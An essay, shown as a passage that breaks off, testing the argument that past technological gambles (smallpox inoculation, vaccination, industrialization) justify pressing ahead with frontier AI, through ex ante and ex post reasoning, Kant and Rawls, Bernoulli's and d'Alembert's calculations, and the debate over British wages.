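# What Earlier Generations' Technological Gambles Left Their Descendants, and What This Shows About Frontier AI

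## What is the argument from our ancestors' gambles?

A technological gamble is the adoption of a technology while its large benefits and large harms are both uncertain. Examples include smallpox inoculation, industrialization, nuclear power and the burning of fossil fuels. In each case, some of the consequences affected people who came later and had no say. Some optimists about artificial intelligence (AI) argue from this history that past generations took large risks, that their descendants are glad they did, and that the present generation should therefore go ahead with frontier AI. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, together with the effort to build stronger ones.

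The argument belongs to a dispute over whether to pause frontier AI development. Many who want a pause fear an existential catastrophe, which is human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. In August the Cato Institute (2026), a Washington think tank, replied to Senator Bernie Sanders's case for a pause. Sanders had pointed to incidents in which AI companies lost control of their models, and to a Stanford University team that synthesized new viruses with AI's help. Cato answered that such events are hardly a reason to stop, and that some of them should even encourage faster development.

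### A recent version

Matthew Barnett, a founder of the AI company Mechanize, wrote the plainest recent version of the argument in a short 2026 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good. One part of the essay is about growth and the other is about risk.

Advocates of a pause often say they support technology and economic growth, with AI as the single exception. Barnett thinks this exception will become harder to defend. In simple growth models, AI that can substitute for human labour raises the rate of economic growth by a factor of ten or more. If the models are right, AI will eventually drive the vast majority of innovation and improvements in living standards, so stopping AI would stop most of that progress. Barnett compares a pause on AI today to a pause on electricity in 1880. Electricity was one technology among many, but halting it would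 have threatened progress in most of the others.

Barnett responds to the claim that AI is the first technology, except perhaps nuclear weapons, to threaten the survival of the species. He argues that major technologies have always endangered somebody's whole world, as farming did for hunter-gatherers, and that AI systems that outlived humanity would matter morally too. He would accept the trade of the familiar world for prosperity in his own time, and is "glad my ancestors took it in theirs".

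The strength of the electricity comparison depends first on the growth forecast. In a comment on the same forum, Barnett quotes the researcher Ajeya Cotra's definition of "transformative AI" as software that affects the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did. Gross world product grew by roughly 0.1% a year before 1700 and by roughly 1% a year after 1850. A second tenfold acceleration, from today's 2–3%, would bring growth of 20–30% a year. The world economy would then more than double within four years, whereas doubling takes 23 to 35 years at present rates. Barnett's median date for this is around 2045. A permanent halt would forfeit this very large gain, while a five-year pause would mostly postpone it, though people who died in the meantime would miss out. The comparison is therefore a stronger argument against an indefinite pause than against a short one.

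The comparison with electricity is also persuasive partly because of hindsight. A pause on electricity in 1880 sounds absurd because everyone now knows how electricity turned out. If engineers of the time had seen a small but real chance that it would kill everybody, the case for a pause would have looked different, however many other inventions depended on it. Barnett himself accepts that extinction from AI is a credible risk, though in his view a small one, and in another comment he argues that general-purpose AI agents are dangerous because they are useful. If so, AI's wide range of uses increases both the benefits a pause would delay and the danger of going ahead, and the comparison accounts only for the benefits. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor use the comparison for a different purpose, likening AI to electricity because they regard both as "normal" technologies (summarized in Berkman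 Klein Center, 2025).

### The argument in premises

Barnett does not number the steps. Written out, they run roughly like this:

1. Earlier people took large technological gambles, and much of the risk fell on people who came later.
2. Those later people gained from the gambles and endorse them.
3. The endorsement of later people, or a good record of past results, supports further gambles of the same kind.
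4. Frontier AI is a gamble of the same kind.

If all four hold, history supports going ahead with frontier AI. Endorsement here means a later person's considered preference that earlier people took the gamble. Someone who enjoys electric light endorses industrialization only if they have thought about its harms, including those to other people, and still prefer that it happened.

The word "or" in premise 3 joins two different arguments. According to the endorsement argument, people are justified in taking a gamble because those who inherit its results will be glad of it. The track-record argument is instead a prediction that the next gamble will probably turn out well, because past gambles mostly did.

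Two invented cases show that whether people are glad a risk was taken, whether it was right to take it, and whether similar risks will turn out well are separate questions. Suppose a trustee bets an orphan's inheritance on a horse at long odds, and the horse wins. The orphan, now a rich adult, may sincerely prefer that the trustee placed the bet. Most people would still think the trustee did wrong, and nobody would treat the orphan's gratitude as evidence about which horse will win the next race. Now suppose a surgeon with an excellent record operates on a patient who never agreed to it. The record is good evidence that the operation will succeed, but it does not settle whether the surgeon may perform it.

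Critics of the ancestors' argument therefore have to answer two claims separately, because an objection to one does not address the other. The first is a forecast about AI based on the historical record, which critics can challenge by showing that the record is too short or too unlike AI to support it. The second is that descendants' gratitude can justify a risk, which critics can challenge by showing that gratitude cannot excuse what their forebears did to others.

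In practice, the endorsement argument and the track-record argument depend on each other. An observer can ask living descendants whether they endorse a past gamble, but endorsement of a gamble still under way, such as AI, is a prediction, which assumes that people will be there to inherit the results and that they will be pleased. An optimist who applies the endorsement argument to AI needs a basis for that prediction, and the track record is the obvious one. The track-record argument, in turn, needs a standard for whether a gamble "turned out well", and its defenders often have in mind the satisfaction of the people who live with the results.

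One can argue from the record alone, without requiring anyone to be grateful. Amar Bhide's Project Syndicate article *The Boring Truth About AI* groups AI with slowly evolving technologies such as telephony and vaccines rather than with nuclear weapons, and objects that experts who warn of catastrophe ignore how gradually new technologies develop and spread. This reasoning depends on AI developing at the pace of the earlier examples, which is a form of premise 4.

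Not every optimist relies on the argument from our ancestors' gambles. In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, Barnett (2026) argues for speed largely on the grounds that it would benefit the billions of people alive today through faster medical progress, much greater prosperity and a wider variety of products. Rejecting the argument from past gambles would not answer this case.

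### Before and after the result

Philosophers and economists distinguish between judging a risky choice ex ante, by what people could know before the result, and judging it ex post, once the result is known. Descendants' gratitude is always an ex post judgement, but the people deciding about frontier AI can only judge ex ante.

Arithmetic makes the gap plain. Suppose a gamble has an even chance of leaving every descendant 10 units better off, and an even chance of leaving every descendant 30 units worse off. Its expected value, the average of the outcomes weighted by their probabilities, is

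(0.5 × 10) − (0.5 × 30) = −10 units per descendant.

By that measure it is a bad bet. Yet in half of the possible histories, everyone who inherits the result is 10 units better off and has reason to be pleased. Their pleasure reflects how much they gained and is very little evidence of the odds their ancestors faced. If the losing outcome instead left no descendants, every descendant who looked back would live in a history where the gamble succeeded, whatever the odds were. This is observer selection, the distortion in evidence that arises because only survivors can examine the record.

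Barnett moves between the two standpoints when he defends the adoption of farming. He grants that past people understood the trade they were making less well than people today understand the present one, and then asks whether it was a bad trade in hindsight. He thinks it wasn't, and disagrees with the writer Jared Diamond, who called agriculture the "worst mistake in the history of the human race". Barnett may well be right about farming, but he addresses only whether the result was good and does not answer an objection about what the first farmers could foresee.

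### Bearers and beneficiaries

A beneficiary gains from a gamble, and a bearer takes on its risk or suffers its harm. One person can be both, like a patient who takes a new drug in the hope of a cure. But people living downstream of a factory may be harmed by its waste and see little of the profit. Phrases such as "our ancestors took the risk" and "we gained" obscure this difference, because the ancestors who made a decision were often not the ones who lived with its dangers, and gains and losses can be just as uneven among the descendants.

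The same difficulty applies here. Barnett concedes that the vast majority of humanity does not develop AI, and that in an important sense only a small number of people are making the trade. He is one of them, and has acknowledged that he stands to profit. He denies that money shaped his opinions, saying that he had argued publicly against AI risk claims and pause proposals since at least 2023, before he intended to start an AI company. That is a fair reply to a charge of motivated reasoning, but it does not address whether it is acceptable for a few people to gamble on everyone else's behalf, a question that would remain even if none of them profited.

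### Kant, Rawls and the labour of earlier generations

People noticed long before AI that later generations benefit from the work of earlier ones. In *Idea for a Universal History from a Cosmopolitan Point of View* (1784), Immanuel Kant found it strange that earlier generations seem to toil only for the sake of later ones, and that only the last should have the luck to live in the building on which all their ancestors had worked. He nevertheless thought this was unavoidable, because human reason needs trial, practice and instruction, and no individual lives long enough to develop it fully, so each generation has to hand on what it has learned. Kant describes the earlier generations' contribution as unintentional.

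Kant reconciled himself to earlier generations toiling for later ones by assuming that each rational being dies "while the species is immortal". People who worry about AI would not grant him that assumption. An existential catastrophe could end the series of generations before any of them enjoyed the results that were meant to justify the toil. Kant also did not base his hopes on the historical record. He thought humanity had followed its course for too short a time to reveal much of the path, and he compared inferring the path to plotting the sun's motion among the stars from the few observations then available. His confidence came from the premise that nature has a purpose. He allowed that under blind chance, human discord might end by annihilating civilization. A modern optimist who does not assume that nature has a purpose can draw reassurance only from the historical record that Kant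 considered too short.

The American philosopher John Rawls treated the relation between generations as a problem of fairness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* credits him with the first systematic account, within a theory of justice, of obligations to future people. The Seven Pillars Institute's *Just Savings Principle* describes the central duty in his account, which is that each generation should save enough material capital to maintain just institutions over time. Rawls looked for principles that people would accept behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing facts that might bias them, including which generation they belong to. He admitted that this device works badly for savings, because the people choosing the principles all live at the same time and could favour themselves by saving nothing. Still, his approach differs in kind from an appeal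 to gratitude, because it rests on what people would agree to before they know whether they will have to save or will benefit from others' savings.

Kant and Rawls both consider cases where earlier generations bear a burden and later ones benefit. A technological gamble can do the reverse, and then the later generation has less to be thankful for. The later generation also can't bargain with the earlier one. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, living people can harm the interests of remote future people, for example by wasting natural resources, but those future people can't affect the well-being of the living. The living usually know only how likely the consequences are.

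Large decisions also affect who will exist to judge them. The encyclopedia cites a European Commission finding that the Erasmus student exchange programme may have led to more than a million births, most of them of children who would very likely not have existed otherwise. Industrialization must have had a far greater effect on who was born later. This leads to what philosophers call the non-identity problem, which is that a bad policy may not be worse for any particular later person, because those people might never have existed without it. The problem is most troublesome for person-affecting views, which hold that outcomes matter only if they are better or worse for particular people, or, in some versions, only for people who already exist.

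### Six questions for each case

The first two premises are historical claims that may be true of one technology and false of another. Six questions help to test them for each technology.

1. Who decided? A person who accepts a risk for the sake of a benefit stands in a different position from a person who has it imposed by a parent, an employer, a government or an earlier century.
2. What did they know? The answer fixes the ex ante judgement. Ignorance can excuse a decision, though it also makes a good result look more like luck.
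3. Who bore the risk? Where the bearers died early or left little trace, the people now available to endorse the gamble are a poor sample of those it affected.
4. Who gained? Premise 2 is at its most persuasive where the people who carried the risk, or their own children, also shared in the gains.
5. How soon did harm show? Harm that appears within weeks gives people a chance to stop or change course. Harm that takes a century to appear leaves the record looking clean in the meantime, and the gamble may pass for a success while its costs are still building up.
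6. Could people undo it? Some damage ends when the practice ends, and later generations can adapt to some of the rest if they have the technology and can afford it. An existential catastrophe lies at the far end of this scale, because it would leave nobody able to repair it.

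## Were inoculation and vaccination gambles with other people's lives?

Smallpox was one of the main causes of death in eighteenth-century Europe, and most of its victims were children. The Swiss mathematician Daniel Bernoulli estimated that it killed about one in eight of the people who caught it and caused about one in thirteen of all deaths. Survivors often had scars, and some went blind, but they almost never caught the disease again. Inoculation and vaccination were both meant to give people this immunity with less risk of death or lasting harm.

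Inoculation, also called variolation, used live smallpox. The operator took fluid from a patient's sores and put it into a small cut in a healthy person's skin. Most people had a mild attack and were then immune, but a few died. Weiss and Esparza (2015), in *The prevention and eradication of smallpox*, put the death rate from early inoculation at about 2%, falling to about 0.3% as practitioners refined the method. Even a person with a mild attack could give others the full disease. Vaccination, which the English physician Edward Jenner tested in 1796, used cowpox instead. Cowpox is a mild infection related to smallpox, so it gave protection without exposing patients or their neighbours to smallpox.

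People in Asia and Africa practised inoculation long before Europeans did. Lady Mary Wortley Montagu, the wife of the British ambassador, saw it in Turkey and arranged it for her son there in 1717. The first British trial, in 1721, used prisoners under sentence of death in Newgate, who accepted inoculation in exchange for their release if they lived. A second trial used orphans from the parish of St James, who were given no choice. Princess Caroline, wife of the future George II, allowed doctors to inoculate her own children only after both trials had gone well.

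### Boston in 1721

When smallpox broke out in Boston in 1721, the minister Cotton Mather urged the town's doctors to try inoculation. He had first heard of it in 1706 from Onesimus, an African man he held as a slave, who had been inoculated as a child. The physician Zabdiel Boylston agreed and, according to *Remarks on the Early History of Medicine in America*, began with his own son and two enslaved Black servants.

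Boylston later published his results in London, where James Jurin, secretary of the Royal Society, was gathering similar figures from all over England. Jurin took the idea from Thomas Nettleton, a Yorkshire physician who had inoculated about sixty people without a death, while 636 of 3,405 people with natural smallpox had died. To avoid arguments about how severe a case was, Jurin recorded only whether each patient lived or died. *Zabdiel Boylston's evaluation of inoculation against smallpox* (2008), in the James Lind Library, an online collection on the history of medical testing, gives both sets of counts. The percentages below are calculated from those counts.

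| | Natural cases | Deaths | Inoculated | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 5,759 | 844 (14.7%) | 282 | 6 (2.1%) |
| England | 22,151 | 2,848 (12.9%) | 624 | 13 (2.1%) |

Natural smallpox was therefore 6.9 times as deadly as inoculation in Boston and 6.2 times as deadly in England. Jurin himself summarized the risk of death as about 1 in 50 from inoculation and 1 in 7 or 8 from natural smallpox, according to Tröhler's *Probabilistic thinking and evaluation of therapies* (2020).

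These ratios overstate what a healthy person stood to gain, because someone who refused inoculation might never catch smallpox. On the Boston figures, inoculation lowered a person's risk of death only if their chance of catching the disease naturally was above roughly one in seven (2.1 divided by 14.7). In 1721 the chance was far higher, as more than half of Boston's about 11,000 inhabitants fell ill.

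Opponents said the comparison was unfair because inoculators turned away pregnant women and people in poor health. This was a reasonable complaint, and no one could have removed the bias at the time, since nobody assigned patients to inoculation at random. But for the bias to explain the whole difference, the inoculated patients would have to have been so healthy that only about 2% of them would have died of natural smallpox. Boylston claimed in the title of his book to have inoculated "all sorts of persons", of all ages and constitutions, possibly in reply to this criticism. His case is also stronger because many operators in England, using varying methods, arrived at almost exactly the same death rate.

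### The risk to the neighbours

William Douglass, another Boston physician, had an objection that these counts do not settle. Boylston's patients were infectious and did not stay in quarantine, so they could give smallpox to people who had not agreed to the risk. In July 1721 a group of Boston doctors warned that inoculation would spread and prolong the infection, according to Historic Bostons' *ANTI-VAXXERs and the smallpox debate of 1721*. The Edward Worth Library's *Boston case study* reports that some of Boylston's neighbours threatened to have him charged with a felony for carrying the disease from one part of town to another.

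Douglass's evidence was a comparison with Boston's previous epidemic, nineteen years earlier. That epidemic had spread gradually over ten to twelve months and killed fewer than 400 people, whereas the one in 1721 spread fast and killed more than twice as many. *On the Contagion of Inoculated Small-Pox*, a letter to a medical journal in 1811, repeats the comparison with approval. But it is weak evidence, because smallpox epidemics varied enormously even without inoculation. Bernoulli knew of some that killed over a third of the people infected and others that killed one in forty. Boston had also grown between the two epidemics.

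But Boylston's patients could have spread smallpox, as Douglass feared, without the table showing it. Anyone who caught the disease from one of them and died would have been counted as a natural death, which would make inoculation look better. If all 282 inoculated people would otherwise have caught smallpox, about 41 of them would have died at Boston's natural rate, so inoculation saved about 35 lives. If only half would have caught it, inoculation saved about 15. Between 15 and 35 extra deaths among the neighbours, out of 844, would therefore have cancelled the benefit, and nobody could have detected so few in the middle of an epidemic.

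Later cases confirmed that inoculated patients could infect others. *On Infection from Inoculated Small Pox*, another letter of 1811, reports that in 1796 a practitioner inoculated a child whose parents kept a shop in a small court. Seventeen people caught smallpox from the child, and eight died. Isolating patients until they had recovered would have removed most of this risk, and doctors came to recommend it. The James Lind Library's account of the dispute notes that Douglass himself was inoculating patients by 1730, when smallpox returned to Boston.

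### Bernoulli's calculation

Bernoulli wanted France to inoculate everybody, and in 1760 he calculated how much longer people would live without smallpox. His paper, *An attempt at a new analysis of the mortality caused by smallpox*, was the first known use of a mathematical model to influence public health policy, according to the biomathematician Sally Blower, who republished it with a commentary in 2004.

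He started from a table by the astronomer Edmond Halley, which gave the number of people in the city of Breslau who survived to each age. Bernoulli adapted it to an imaginary group of 1,300 newborns, of whom 1,000 reached their first birthday and 565 reached the age of 25. Since the mortality lists did not record the ages of smallpox victims, he made two simplifying assumptions. Each year the disease attacks one in eight of the people who have not yet had it, and it kills one in eight of those it attacks, whatever their age. If P people are alive at age x, the number S who have never had smallpox is then

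S = 8P / (7e^(x/8) + 1),

where e is the constant 2.718. At age one, for instance, 896 of the 1,000 living children have not had it. One eighth of this group catches smallpox in a year and one eighth of those patients die, which gave Bernoulli the number of smallpox deaths at each age. He then removed those deaths and let the children who would have died of smallpox face all other diseases at the usual rates. In the world without smallpox, 644 of the 1,300 reach the age of 25.

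The group of 1,300 people lives a total of 34,605 years with smallpox, an average of 26 years 7 months each. Without smallpox, the total is 38,706 years, an average of 29 years 9 months.

Inoculation had a price, and Bernoulli asked how high it could go. Suppose that it kills a fraction r of all newborns at once and protects the others completely. The group then lives 38,706 × (1 − r) years in total, and the average life is no longer than before when

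38,706 × (1 − r) = 34,605, so r = 1 − (34,605 / 38,706) ≈ 0.106.

Inoculating every newborn would therefore raise the average lifespan as long as it killed fewer than about 10.6% of them (100 in 943). Bernoulli thought the true risk was at worst 1 in 200. The average lifespan would be 29 years 7 months at that risk, and still about 29 years 2 months at Boston's 2.1%.

He also considered contagion. If everyone were inoculated, he reckoned, more people would have smallpox than before, in the ratio of 13 to 8, but their cases would be 13 times less severe and 4 times less contagious. He concluded that natural smallpox was 32 times as great a source of infection. That may be a good answer for a country that inoculates everybody, but it is a poor one to Douglass, who was concerned about a town where a few people had inoculated smallpox and thousands of their neighbours had no protection.

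The philosopher Nick Bostrom has since applied the same form of calculation to advanced AI, which he compares to surgery. This form of calculation also leaves out who gains and who loses. Bernoulli saw this and worked out what would happen if inoculation killed 100 of every 943 newborns. Of the 1,300, 138 would die at once, and 909 would reach their first birthday, compared with 1,000 without inoculation. The numbers of survivors would be about equal by the age of fifteen, and at 25 there would be 576 instead of 565. Bernoulli still counted this as a benefit to society, because "the loss would fall solely on children useless to the State" while the gain came at the ages when people work and have families.

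Bernoulli was just as direct about how to persuade the public. His *Reflexions sur les avantages de l'inoculation*, a shorter essay published in a magazine the same year, proposed that the authorities inoculate all suitable children in an orphans' hospital and publish the results. The only drawback he foresaw was that frightened mothers might bring fewer babies to the hospital in the first year. He believed the risk to the orphans was close to nothing. A London hospital had reported 1 death in 593 inoculations, and by his estimate about 1 in 661 four-year-olds would die in any given fortnight anyway. His point about the size of the risk was fair, but the orphans, like the ones in St James, would have taken that risk partly so that other children's parents could learn from the results.

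### D'Alembert's reply

The French mathematician Jean Le Rond d'Alembert criticized Bernoulli's work before the Academy of Sciences in Paris in November 1760. He also favoured inoculation, but he did not think an average could settle whether a particular person should accept it.

D'Alembert's argument concerns when the loss and the gain come. Suppose a man can expect to live another 30 years, and inoculation has a 1-in-300 chance of killing him. His expected loss is 30/300, or a tenth of a year, which looks trivial beside an expected gain of several years. D'Alembert replied that the man faces all the danger within a month, while the additional years come at the end of his life, when he may be too infirm to enjoy them. No one had a rule for how much more an immediate danger should count than a distant one, so the loss could not simply be subtracted from the gain.

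d'Alembert, in *On the Duration of Life* (1768), made the point again with a lottery. Half of those who enter die on the spot and the rest live to 100. A newborn's expected life in this lottery is 50 years, well above the 26 or so of Halley's table, yet d'Alembert thought nobody would want to enter. Bernoulli had used a very similar example to reach the opposite conclusion. He imagined 1,000 children with 20,000 years of life to share, and asked whether the State should prefer them all to die at 20, or half to die in the cradle and half to live to 40. He chose the second, since a population that always died at 20 would soon die out. The two men were answering different questions. Bernoulli was advising a king about a population, and d'Alembert was thinking of someone deciding whether to take part.

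D'Alembert was mistaken to treat inoculation as adding three years to the end of everyone's life. Gosztonyi (2021) observes in *How history of mathematics can help to face a crisis situation* that he does not seem to have considered that the gain was an average. Most people in Bernoulli's model gain nothing, while a minority who would have died of smallpox, usually in childhood, gain decades. By Bernoulli's figures, half of all smallpox deaths happened before the age of four and a half. For a baby, the choice was between a small danger this month and a considerably larger one over the next few years, so the reward was not remote. D'Alembert's objection has more force for an adult of thirty who has not yet had the disease.

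His objection about the data was stronger. He argued that the risks of catching smallpox and of dying from it must vary with age. Dietz and Heesterbeek (2002), in *Daniel Bernoulli's epidemiological model revisited*, used records from The Hague and Verona to estimate this variation. The chance of catching smallpox peaked at around the age of seven, and the chance of dying from it was lowest at around fifteen. These variations change Bernoulli's exact figures but are unlikely to reverse his conclusion, because the real risk of inoculation was far below the break-even point.

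D'Alembert also described a father deciding whether to have his son inoculated. If the father refuses and the boy later dies of smallpox, nature has killed him. If the father consents and the boy dies within weeks, he will feel that he killed his son, and the good odds will not comfort him. The father could use Bernoulli's arithmetic to work out which choice gave his son the better chance, but not whether he was entitled to make that choice for someone else. In this case, though, refusing was also a choice on the boy's behalf, and by Bernoulli's numbers it gave him a worse chance.

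### From Jenner to eradication

Jenner knew that people who had caught cowpox did not seem to get smallpox. On 14 May 1796 he gave cowpox to James Phipps, a boy of eight, and six weeks later he inoculated him with smallpox to test whether the cowpox had protected him, which it had. Weiss and Esparza point out that inoculation with smallpox was the standard protection at the time, so although the experiment looks reckless today, many parents already chose this part of it for their children. The new part was giving him cowpox first.

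Douglass's objection did not apply to vaccination, because a vaccinated child could not start a smallpox outbreak. The risk to neighbours now came from people who stayed unprotected. Britain banned inoculation with live smallpox in 1840 and made infant vaccination compulsory in 1853, so the state decided a question that d'Alembert had left to the father. Some people protested violently, and opponents included Alfred Russel Wallace, who had arrived at the theory of natural selection independently of Darwin. In 1898 Parliament allowed parents to refuse on grounds of conscience.

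In 1801 Jenner predicted that vaccination would wipe out smallpox. When the World Health Organization (WHO) began its intensified campaign in 1967, smallpox still infected 10 to 16 million people a year and killed 2.6 million. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977, and the WHO declared the disease eradicated in 1980. Countries then stopped routine smallpox vaccination. People born since then face neither the disease nor the small risk of the vaccine, although two countries still hold stocks of the virus.

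*Cure or Protection* (Eriksen, 2013) argues that for most of the eighteenth century inoculators aimed to bring people as safely as possible through a disease that seemed unavoidable, and that nobody clearly proposed eradicating smallpox until the end of the century. Eradication, the greatest benefit that followed, was therefore not part of the inoculators' reasoning in the 1720s. Inoculation was a good bet for Boylston's adult patients themselves because it replaced a much larger risk with a 2% one, and it would have been a good bet even if smallpox had never disappeared.

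Vaccines against other diseases have brought gains on a similar scale. In 2024 Andrew Shattock and colleagues estimated in *The Lancet* that vaccination had averted 154 million deaths since 1974, when the WHO launched its global immunization programme. About 146 million of these were among children under five, and measles vaccine alone prevented roughly 94 million. The total excludes smallpox and comes from a model, since nobody can observe how many people would have died without vaccines. But even if the estimate is much too high, vaccines have saved an enormous number of lives.

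### The Cutter accident

The United States government licensed Jonas Salk's polio vaccine on 12 April 1955, just after it had succeeded in a field trial with 1.8 million children. The vaccine contained poliovirus that manufacturers were supposed to kill with formaldehyde, but some batches from Cutter Laboratories in California still contained live virus. Those batches paralysed about 200 people and killed ten, according to the physician Paul Offit's *The Cutter Incident* (2005). Many of the victims had never received the vaccine and caught polio from vaccinated children, the same kind of harm that Douglass had feared in Boston.

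Cutter withdrew its vaccine on 27 April, fifteen days after the licence, and in May the government suspended the whole programme while it inspected the manufacturers. Officials tightened the rules for killing the virus and testing each batch, and set up a larger federal agency to supervise vaccines. Two of the injured families sued, and a jury found that Cutter had not been negligent but still had to pay. That verdict helped victims obtain compensation from companies that had followed the rules. It also made vaccines a riskier business, and in 1986, after several manufacturers had left the market, Congress created a scheme to compensate injured people without proof of fault.

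The successful field trial was good evidence for Salk's method, but the families who relied on it in April also depended on a factory process that the trial had not tested. Polio vaccination continued after the accident because the error was in the manufacturing and inspectors could find and correct it.

### Do people endorse vaccination?

Most people appear to think vaccination is worth its risks. In a 2023 Pew Research Center survey, 88% of American adults said the benefits of the childhood vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella outweigh the risks, and 10% said the opposite. Support for requiring vaccination is weaker and has fallen. In the same survey, 70% said healthy children should have to be vaccinated to attend state schools, down from 82% in 2019. Gallup found in 2024 that 40% of Americans considered it extremely important for parents to vaccinate their children, down from 64%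 in 2001.

This is fairly good evidence of endorsement, but not quite the kind the optimist needs. The pollsters asked about modern vaccines, which are far safer than inoculation was in 1721, not whether Boylston should have gone ahead. We also have no opinions from the people who died of inoculation or caught smallpox from an inoculated neighbour. The decline may be partly due to the success of vaccines, since a parent who has never seen a child with measles has little experience to weigh against a rumour about the vaccine.

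### The six questions

The people who bore the risk of inoculation were largely the same people who gained from it. An adult in Boston who went to Boylston was already in danger of catching smallpox that year, and accepted a smaller danger to escape a larger one. If the treatment worked, the protection lasted for life. Because refusing was also dangerous, the choice could be reasonable even at a death rate that no regulator would accept in a vaccine today.

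The harm also showed quickly. The Edward Worth Library quotes an early account of an inoculated child who recovered in about two weeks, and Bernoulli allowed a month for the illness to run its course. Boylston had little more to go on than reports from Africa and Turkey, so his first patients took a bigger gamble than his final figures suggest. But each result was available before many more people had to decide, and within five years Jurin could publish counts from hundreds of inoculations. Doctors could also change the method or give it up. Boston's officials eventually made Boylston stop, and in 1955 it took about two weeks to get Cutter's vaccine off the market. Stopping couldn't help those who had already died, but the damage did not keep growing afterward, except where an infection had already passed to someone else.

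The record on consent is worse. Parents chose for their children, owners for the people they enslaved, and governments for prisoners and later for whole populations. For most of the children the choice was probably in their interest, since they were likely to catch smallpox anyway. People who caught smallpox from an inoculated neighbour have the strongest complaint. They too might have caught it anyway, but they had no say in the added risk and got no protection in return.

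## Who paid for industrialization, and who gained?

Britain was the first country to industrialize. Between about 1760 and 1870, machines took over spinning and then weaving, coal and steam did work that had once needed muscle, wind or water, and small towns grew into large cities. People could judge inoculation within a few years by comparing deaths, but nobody could make a similar count for industrialization, which changed wages, health, family life and foreign trade over several generations. Historians still disagree about how the workers who lived through it fared.

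### The standard-of-living debate

People were already arguing about who gained from industrialization while it was under way. In *The Condition of the Working Class in England* (1845), Friedrich Engels, the son of a cotton manufacturer and later Karl Marx's co-author, accused industrialists of growing rich on the misery of wage earners. A century later, the historians T. S. Ashton and R. M. Hartwell argued that most workers' living standards had risen, while Eric Hobsbawm and E. P. Thompson argued that they had stagnated or fallen.

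Almost everyone now accepts that industrialization eventually made British people better off, but there is still disagreement about when. According to Econlib, an online economics library, pessimists see no marked improvement before the 1840s or 1850s, whereas most optimists think living standards were rising by the 1810s or 1820s, or even earlier. If the pessimists are right, a child who started working in a mill at ten in 1800 would have been at least fifty before living standards clearly improved.

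### Engels' pause

The economic historian Robert Allen made the best-known modern version of the pessimists' case in *Engels' pause* (2009). He compared output per worker with the real wage, which is what a worker's pay could buy at the prices of the time. Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker rose by 46%, but the average real wage rose by only 12%. Wages caught up between 1840 and 1900, when output per worker rose by 90% and the real wage by 123%. His growth rates for shorter periods show that real wages stayed flat in the first three decades of the nineteenth century.

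| Period | Output per worker, growth per year | Real wage, growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.26% | 0.39% |
| 1800–1830 | 0.63% | 0.00% |
| 1830–1860 | 1.12% | 0.86% |
| 1860–1900 | 1.03% | 1.61% |

Allen explains the pause with a model of how the economy saved. The new inventions made machinery and buildings more profitable, and the rate of profit rose from about 10% in the late eighteenth century to over 20% in the mid-nineteenth. Profits grew from about a fifth of national income to more than two-fifths, while the workers' share fell from about 60% to around half. In the model, savings come from property owners, so their incomes limited how fast the country could build mills and railways. By the middle of the nineteenth century, investment had caught up with the new technology, after which wages rose along with output.

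If Allen is right, low wages in the early decades helped pay for higher wages later. In that case, the workers of 1820 were somewhat like the labourers in Kant's image, who constructed a building that only later generations would live in.

### How solid are the wage figures?

Allen's result depends on the wage series used. The 12% rise comes from Charles Feinstein, who combined manual workers' earnings with a cost-of-living index. Allen's own price index gives a somewhat larger rise. Gregory Clark, the leading recent optimist, finds a much larger one, though Allen considers his figures unconvincing. *Unreal wages?* (Humphries and Weisdorf, 2018) also finds a larger rise, using 6,800 payments to men hired by the year.

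*Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2020) compares these series and corrects the growth in output per worker from 46% to 39%. The table's last column divides each rise in wages by that 39%.

| Wage series | Rise in real wages, 1780–1840 | Wages relative to output per worker |
|---|---|---|
| Feinstein | 12% | down 19% |
| Allen | 18% | down 15% |
| Humphries and Weisdorf | 35% | down 3% |
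| Clark | 46.5% | up 5% |

In the last two rows the pause almost disappears. But the higher incomes that Humphries and Weisdorf found came partly from working more days. Earlier researchers had estimated annual income by multiplying the daily wage by 250. Humphries and Weisdorf estimate that the working year grew from under 150 days in the Middle Ages to well over 300 during the Industrial Revolution. A labourer who works 300 days instead of 250 at the same daily wage earns 20% more but has 50 fewer free days. Whether he is better off depends on how freely he chose the extra work and what he could buy with the money.

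Crafts doesn't rely on the generous wage series. He keeps Allen's wages and argues that the workers' share of national income hardly changed. That share is

(w/p) ÷ (Y/L),

where w is the money wage, p is the price of what the country produces, and Y/L is output per worker. Allen lacked good yearly figures for p and had to use the prices of what workers bought. The two diverged, because cotton cloth and other exports were getting cheaper much faster than the cost of living was falling. With the newer figures, the workers' share rises slightly, from 55.8% in 1800 to 60.2% in 1860. Profits did take a larger share than before, but at the expense of landowners' rents.

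On this account, wages grew slowly mainly because the whole economy did. By 1820 output per worker was only 15.9% higher than in 1770, and real wages were 11.6% higher. Crafts therefore warns that economists who want a precedent for AI reducing workers' share of income must look elsewhere. This is a good answer to the charge that owners took everything, but it matters less to the question of who paid, because a family's meals depended on what its wages could buy, which hardly improved for fifty years.

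The newest major study puts most of the blame on population growth. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, estimated English productivity from 1250 to 1870. In the simplest version of their model, the real wage W is

W = (1 − α) × A × (Z/L)^α,

where A is productivity, Z is the fixed amount of land, L is the number of workers, and α measures how much production depends on land. Better methods raise A and therefore wages. More workers mean less land for each of them, which lowers wages. The Black Death gave the researchers one way to estimate α, since it cut the population drastically and wages rose. They then treated the wage changes that population could not explain as changes in productivity.

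"When Did Growth Begin?" finds no productivity growth in England before 1600, about 2% a decade from 1600 to 1800, and about 5% a decade from 1810 to 1860. Rapid population growth in the eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries held wages down while productivity was rising. Crafts estimates that by 1820 Britain had about 35% more people than the old economy could have supported at constant wages. In earlier times each additional 1% of population had lowered wages by about 0.7%, so an extra 35% would have lowered them by about a quarter.

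Population growth explains the pause in wage growth better than greed does. It also supports the optimistic view of industrialization, because workers' wages held steady under conditions that would once have made them fall.

### Work that the wage series miss

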